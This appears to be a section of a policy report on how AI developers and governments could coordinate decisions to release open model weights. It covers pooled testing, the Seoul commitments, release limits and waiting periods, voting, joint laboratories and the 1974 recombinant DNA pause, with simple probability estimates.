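In collective deliberation, members exchange data and arguments before anyone acts, hoping their estimates will converge. Meta-rationality requires no communication. Each member raises its threshold for acting, because its decision matters only if everyone else was less optimistic. In moral deference, members can still disagree but leave the decision to the group, an existing institution or one chosen member.

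The table applies these ideas to five developers with equivalent models and independent errors.

| How the five decide | Harmful release (V* = −1) | Good release (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone, threshold of zero | 58% | 99.99% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts alone, threshold of 1 | 11% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

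Averaging the developers' estimates works best because errors in opposite directions cancel. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, so the harmful release looks good only if the average is more than two standard deviations too high. A vote discards some information because it gives a developer that is sure of the harm the same weight as one with slight doubts.

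Sharing the decision helps less when developers' errors are correlated. If half the variance in their errors is shared, developers who act on their average estimate would choose the harmful release 10% of the time, about as often as they would by majority vote (11%).

### Pooling test results

The nearest thing to collective deliberation in AI is a network of government institutes that test models. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement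 and evaluations driven forward*. China, India, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland are not members.

The network's joint tests have mostly been meant to improve testing methods. According to Singapore AISI, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024 on mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge. They recorded settings such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers, to see how these affected the results. Meta had published the weights months earlier, so the tests could not have influenced the release, and none of them measured a dangerous ability.

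Later exercises dealt more directly with safety. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Another tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information, according to the government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

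In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. The advice should help evaluators tell whether two results differ because of the models or the methods. But the network does not examine every strong model before release, and no developer has to wait for its findings.

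Tests that a developer keeps private do little to help other developers. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. But sharing everything would also be a problem, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a virus could itself be dangerous. Canada's institute recommends being as open as possible while withholding sensitive details of weapons tests, hacking tests and ways to bypass safeguards. Evaluators could still tell other developers that a model had crossed a danger threshold without explaining how.

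Using the same methods can also lead to the same mistakes. If all five developers used a single test, the risk would stay at 16%, while averaging the results of five independent tests would reduce it to 1%. The institutes therefore have good reason to agree on how to report results but keep designing some of their tests separately.

### The Seoul promises

The 2024 Seoul commitments are the main attempt to get developers to raise their own thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to respect its own risk limits and to publish them before a summit in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

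Six of the twenty signatories came from middle powers. By December 2025, Cohere of Canada, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea had published frameworks. Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had not, and Samsung's covered only AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

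The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral had still not published a full framework by June 2026, when its evidence collection ended. The index ranked Mistral last of nine companies, with an F. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and the grades are its reviewers' judgements, but anyone can check whether a framework is public. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because the EU code it signed requires one, but that would not satisfy the Seoul promise to publish one.

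Publishing is also the easiest promise to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median. Cohere, G42 and Naver are not known to have had a model that tested the limits they set.

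The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This makes commercial sense, but it removes the main benefit of a company setting its own threshold, which is that it needs no agreement with anyone else.

The commitments also leave out many of the developers most likely to publish. Of the nine near-frontier developers in the United States and China, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Z.ai had signed by December 2025, while Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi had not. If all nine have equivalent models and independent errors, raising the five signatories' threshold to 1 while the others stay at zero would reduce the chance of the harmful release only from 79% to 55%. That estimate is optimistic because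 each signatory chooses its own limit and Z.ai has no published framework.

The newest commitments do not fill this gap. In February 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, Sarvam and India's BharatGen signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group, a consultancy, these concern measuring how people use AI and testing it across languages and cultures. Brookings (2026) saw the New Delhi summit as a shift from safety towards the spread of AI and economic development.

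### Limits and waiting periods

A common limit would stop each developer from choosing its own threshold. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer publishes a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a model's danger depends on its developers' safeguards and tests, and on whether they are willing or required to hold it back. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposals for legislation include risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside the companies.

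A limit also needs a way to change, because a dangerous ability may become tolerable once defences improve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty capping the computation used for training might be relaxed. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the cap.

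Members could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest builders have needed about that long to complete a frontier data centre, so the other members could respond if a country outside the treaty started catching up. This notice would be less useful for a rule against open release, since a developer with a finished model can publish it in a day. Finke's scenario also has NATO and China as signatories, which would include France and Canada but leave out South Korea, Japan, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

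Another option is a waiting period, during which defenders get a model before the public does. Commey points out that early access helps only if defenders put protections in place before the weights come out and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ and the window lasts for time τ, the chance that defenders succeed is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

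Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year, so adversaries need a little over a year on average. The fastest deployment rate Commey considers is 4 a year, or an average of three months. These rates are illustrative, not measured. The table applies them to the delays before three developers published their weights.

| Model | Delay before the weights | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|
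| Kimi K3 (2026) | 11 days | 11% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 23 days | 22% |
| OpenAI's largest GPT-2 (2019) | 264 days | 79% |

Moonshot and Mistral let the public use hosted versions during the delay, so defenders' real advantage was even smaller. A useful delay would have to last months. Few developers would wait that long if they feared a rival could publish first, but a shared rule could remove that fear.

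For example, developers could agree not to publish a model with a new ability until six months after that ability first appears in a hosted model. Judged by overall ability, this rule would have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about four months and Large 4 by five weeks at most. It would mainly affect the fastest followers, which are Chinese. Developers would also need to agree on a test for when an ability has first appeared.

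### A vote among developers

In a real vote, the developers capable of a release would follow the majority. For V* = −1, each developer wrongly favours the release with probability p = 0.159. The chance that at least three of five do so is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 3%.

The three terms cover three, four and five votes in favour. With separate decisions, the chance is 58%.

A single holdout undoes much of this gain. If four developers follow the majority but the fifth publishes whenever its own estimate is above zero, the chance rises from 3% to 17%. If the holdout also has a threshold of −1, it rises to 51%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest excluding such a member from the vote, since it would influence the others while staying free to act alone. In this example, exclusion leaves the risk at 17%, because the four would then need three votes in favour and the fifth would act alone as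 before, but it might still encourage the holdout to join.

An agreement to decide releases by vote would have to settle who votes, which is harder than counting the votes. If each of the nine near-frontier developers in the United States and China had one vote, the five Chinese companies would have a majority. The US government would be unlikely to accept that, and France's Mistral would have at most one vote in ten. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to capable actors leaves out those who never built the capability because they thought it harmful, so the electorate may lean towards release. They consider giving a vote to everyone affected, which for published weights means nearly everyone.

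No group of developers is known to have proposed such a vote, and competitors that agree to withhold products could face trouble under competition law. But a developer can apply a version of the rule alone, by releasing a model only if it thinks most of the others would approve. This works without communication if the developer guesses correctly. Guessing would be easier if developers published their test results and their reasons for withholding models.

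### Joint laboratories

Governments could also reduce the number of developers by creating a joint one. Brookings published the newest detailed proposal for this in September 2026. It is meant to preserve middle powers' independence, but would also reduce the number of release decisions as a side effect.

Whether a joint laboratory lowers the risk depends on whether its members would otherwise have built their own. Suppose five middle powers would each have built a near-frontier developer. With the existing nine, that would make 14, and the chance of the harmful release would be 91%. If the five built one joint laboratory instead, the chance would be 82%. But if none of them could have reached the frontier alone, the joint laboratory would raise the number of developers from nine to ten and the risk from 79% to 82%. Requiring a majority of the five governments to approve each release would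 lower the risk to about 80%.

Such projects are difficult to organise. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware that would compete with American and Chinese technology. The stack would work only if participating countries agreed on common standards for buying and using AI. The memo warns that the US government might see the project as a threat and offer individual members separate deals to break it up.

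### Access in return for restraint

The same memo considers a bargain in which the United States guarantees a country access to its best models in return for safety and security commitments. Such a deal could deter developers that gain from publishing. The self-interested developers described earlier gain 0.75 from publishing and count half of the consequences for the world. If publishing also meant losing access worth 1.25, their threshold would rise from −1.5 to 1, and the chance that at least one of five made the harmful release would fall from 99.7% to 11%.

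This works only if the developers trust the offer. A developer that sees a 40% chance of losing its access whatever it does has less to lose by publishing. It would value the access at 0.75, its threshold would be zero, and the chance that at least one of the five publishes would be 58%. Such doubt is reasonable after the US government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that the reaction abroad was more about America's "kill switch" than the dangers of the models.

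The memo identifies two other obstacles. Countries without something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, have little bargaining power. Many governments also care more about jobs and development than about catastrophic risks, so they may see safety commitments as a burden they take on for someone else's concern. The offer is also less valuable if free models remain only a few months behind.

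Chips could also serve as an inducement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in mechanisms to enforce agreed rules, and limits on the size of computing clusters that use chips without these mechanisms. Countries would have to keep renegotiating the limits, because the scheme could not stop a country that makes its own chips from producing unrestricted ones. Few middle powers could make their own chips soon, so the scheme would bind them more tightly than it would bind China. It would not affect a copy of a finished model running on older machines.

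### Joining, cheating and holding out

The table compares the mechanisms on four points that affect whether an agreement would last.

| Mechanism | Who must join | How others detect cheating | What a holdout gains | Does it favour the leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Developers of strong models and capable evaluators | Retesting the released model | Free use of published findings | Slightly, as they have more testing staff |
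| Seoul-style promises | Every developer willing to publish | Reading frameworks, though private decisions stay hidden | Customers who want fewer restrictions | Little |
| Limit or wait for open weights | Every developer with the capability | The weights appear online | Users and prestige from publishing first | Yes, if hosted models are exempt |
| Majority vote | Every capable developer | The weights appear online | Freedom to ignore the result | Yes, if only capable developers vote |
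| Joint laboratory | Governments that would otherwise build alone | Partners see a rival project's budget or chips | Full control of its own model | No, it creates a competitor |
| Access for restraint | The supplier and each recipient | The weights appear online | Freedom to publish, at the cost of access | Yes, recipients stay dependent |

A developer that breaks an agreement limiting open weights can hardly hide it, unless it publishes anonymously or pretends that someone stole the file. But detecting the release doesn't prevent the harm, so the agreement has to rely on inspections beforehand or on the fear of later penalties. A developer's refusal to join causes the fewest problems when the agreement is to share testing, because a developer outside the network can still learn from the warnings the network publishes.

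### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists once stopped a promising line of research by agreement. By the early 1970s they had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, and some of them feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone the experiments that worried them most.

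The pause held until February 1975, when scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of this research, turned the conclusions into official guidelines in 1976. Bostrom and colleagues cite the pause as a case in which a group facing the curse created a new procedure for deciding together.

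Several things made this easier than it would be for AI. The pause covered only certain experiments and had an obvious end, the planned conference. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants, so funders could enforce the result. Scientists also had to publish their work to get credit for it, which made secret violations less rewarding. Commercial genetic engineering had barely begun. By contrast, Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market's value is now tied to expectations about AI. American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

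AI also has no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, which let biologists keep working while making an escape less harmful. No method yet reliably stops a skilled user from removing a published model's safeguards.

Some people in the AI industry are willing to call for collective restraint, as Berg did. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of leading laboratories asked for international tools to slow development. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing these tools voluntarily before the US government got involved. But the companies' own calls for a pause are conditional. The Future of Life Institute found that each would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that all could verify. No company had offered to stop first or defined what would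 trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. The biologists had planned a conference to address what would end their pause.

The success of the DNA pause is also limited evidence that such pauses are needed, because the disasters its organisers feared might not have happened even without the precautions. The pause does show that competitors can stop for several months without a treaty.

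### Rules written by those ahead

Middle powers can object that the countries and companies asking for restraint already have what they want others to give up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar complaint about *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to go public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI wants democratic governments to set the rules instead of companies acting alone. For a Korean or Emirati developer, this may only mean that the American government sets the rules instead of an American company.

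Closed developers' incentives give the objection some force. Commey explains that a closed developer earns subscription revenue and keeps its users dependent whether or not withholding the weights makes anyone safer. It may therefore favour more restriction than is good for society. A ban on strong open models would cost it little and remove its cheapest competitors. A waiting period would also limit competition, since the first company to offer an ability could sell it for six months while its rivals waited.

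One reply is that a limit on a particular danger need not favour the leading developer. A rule that bars every company from offering help with making a virus, whether through published weights or a hosted service, will usually constrain frontier developers first. It would still allow Korean models for business or Swiss models for translation. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* concedes that open models pose special problems at the frontier, where the risks may be unfamiliar. The remaining disagreement is about who must prove what before a release.

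Another response is to let middle powers help write the rules. Kenya and Singapore already belong to the testing network, although neither has a near-frontier developer. If the countries that would suffer the harm could vote, middle powers could outvote the two leading states. Those states would then have to accept decisions they disliked, which they have not yet offered to do. Brookings reports that the United States may support voluntary cooperation but opposes formal global governance of AI.

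Middle powers also have their own reason to want restraint, since a virus or cyberattack can cross their borders no matter who published the model. Finke suggests that countries accepted nuclear inspections, which limited their sovereignty, because they strongly believed in the danger. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found no such belief about AI in most debates on sovereignty, where large shared risks seem remote, but expects that serious harm across borders could change this. An agreement reached only after such harm would come too late to recall the model weights that caused it.
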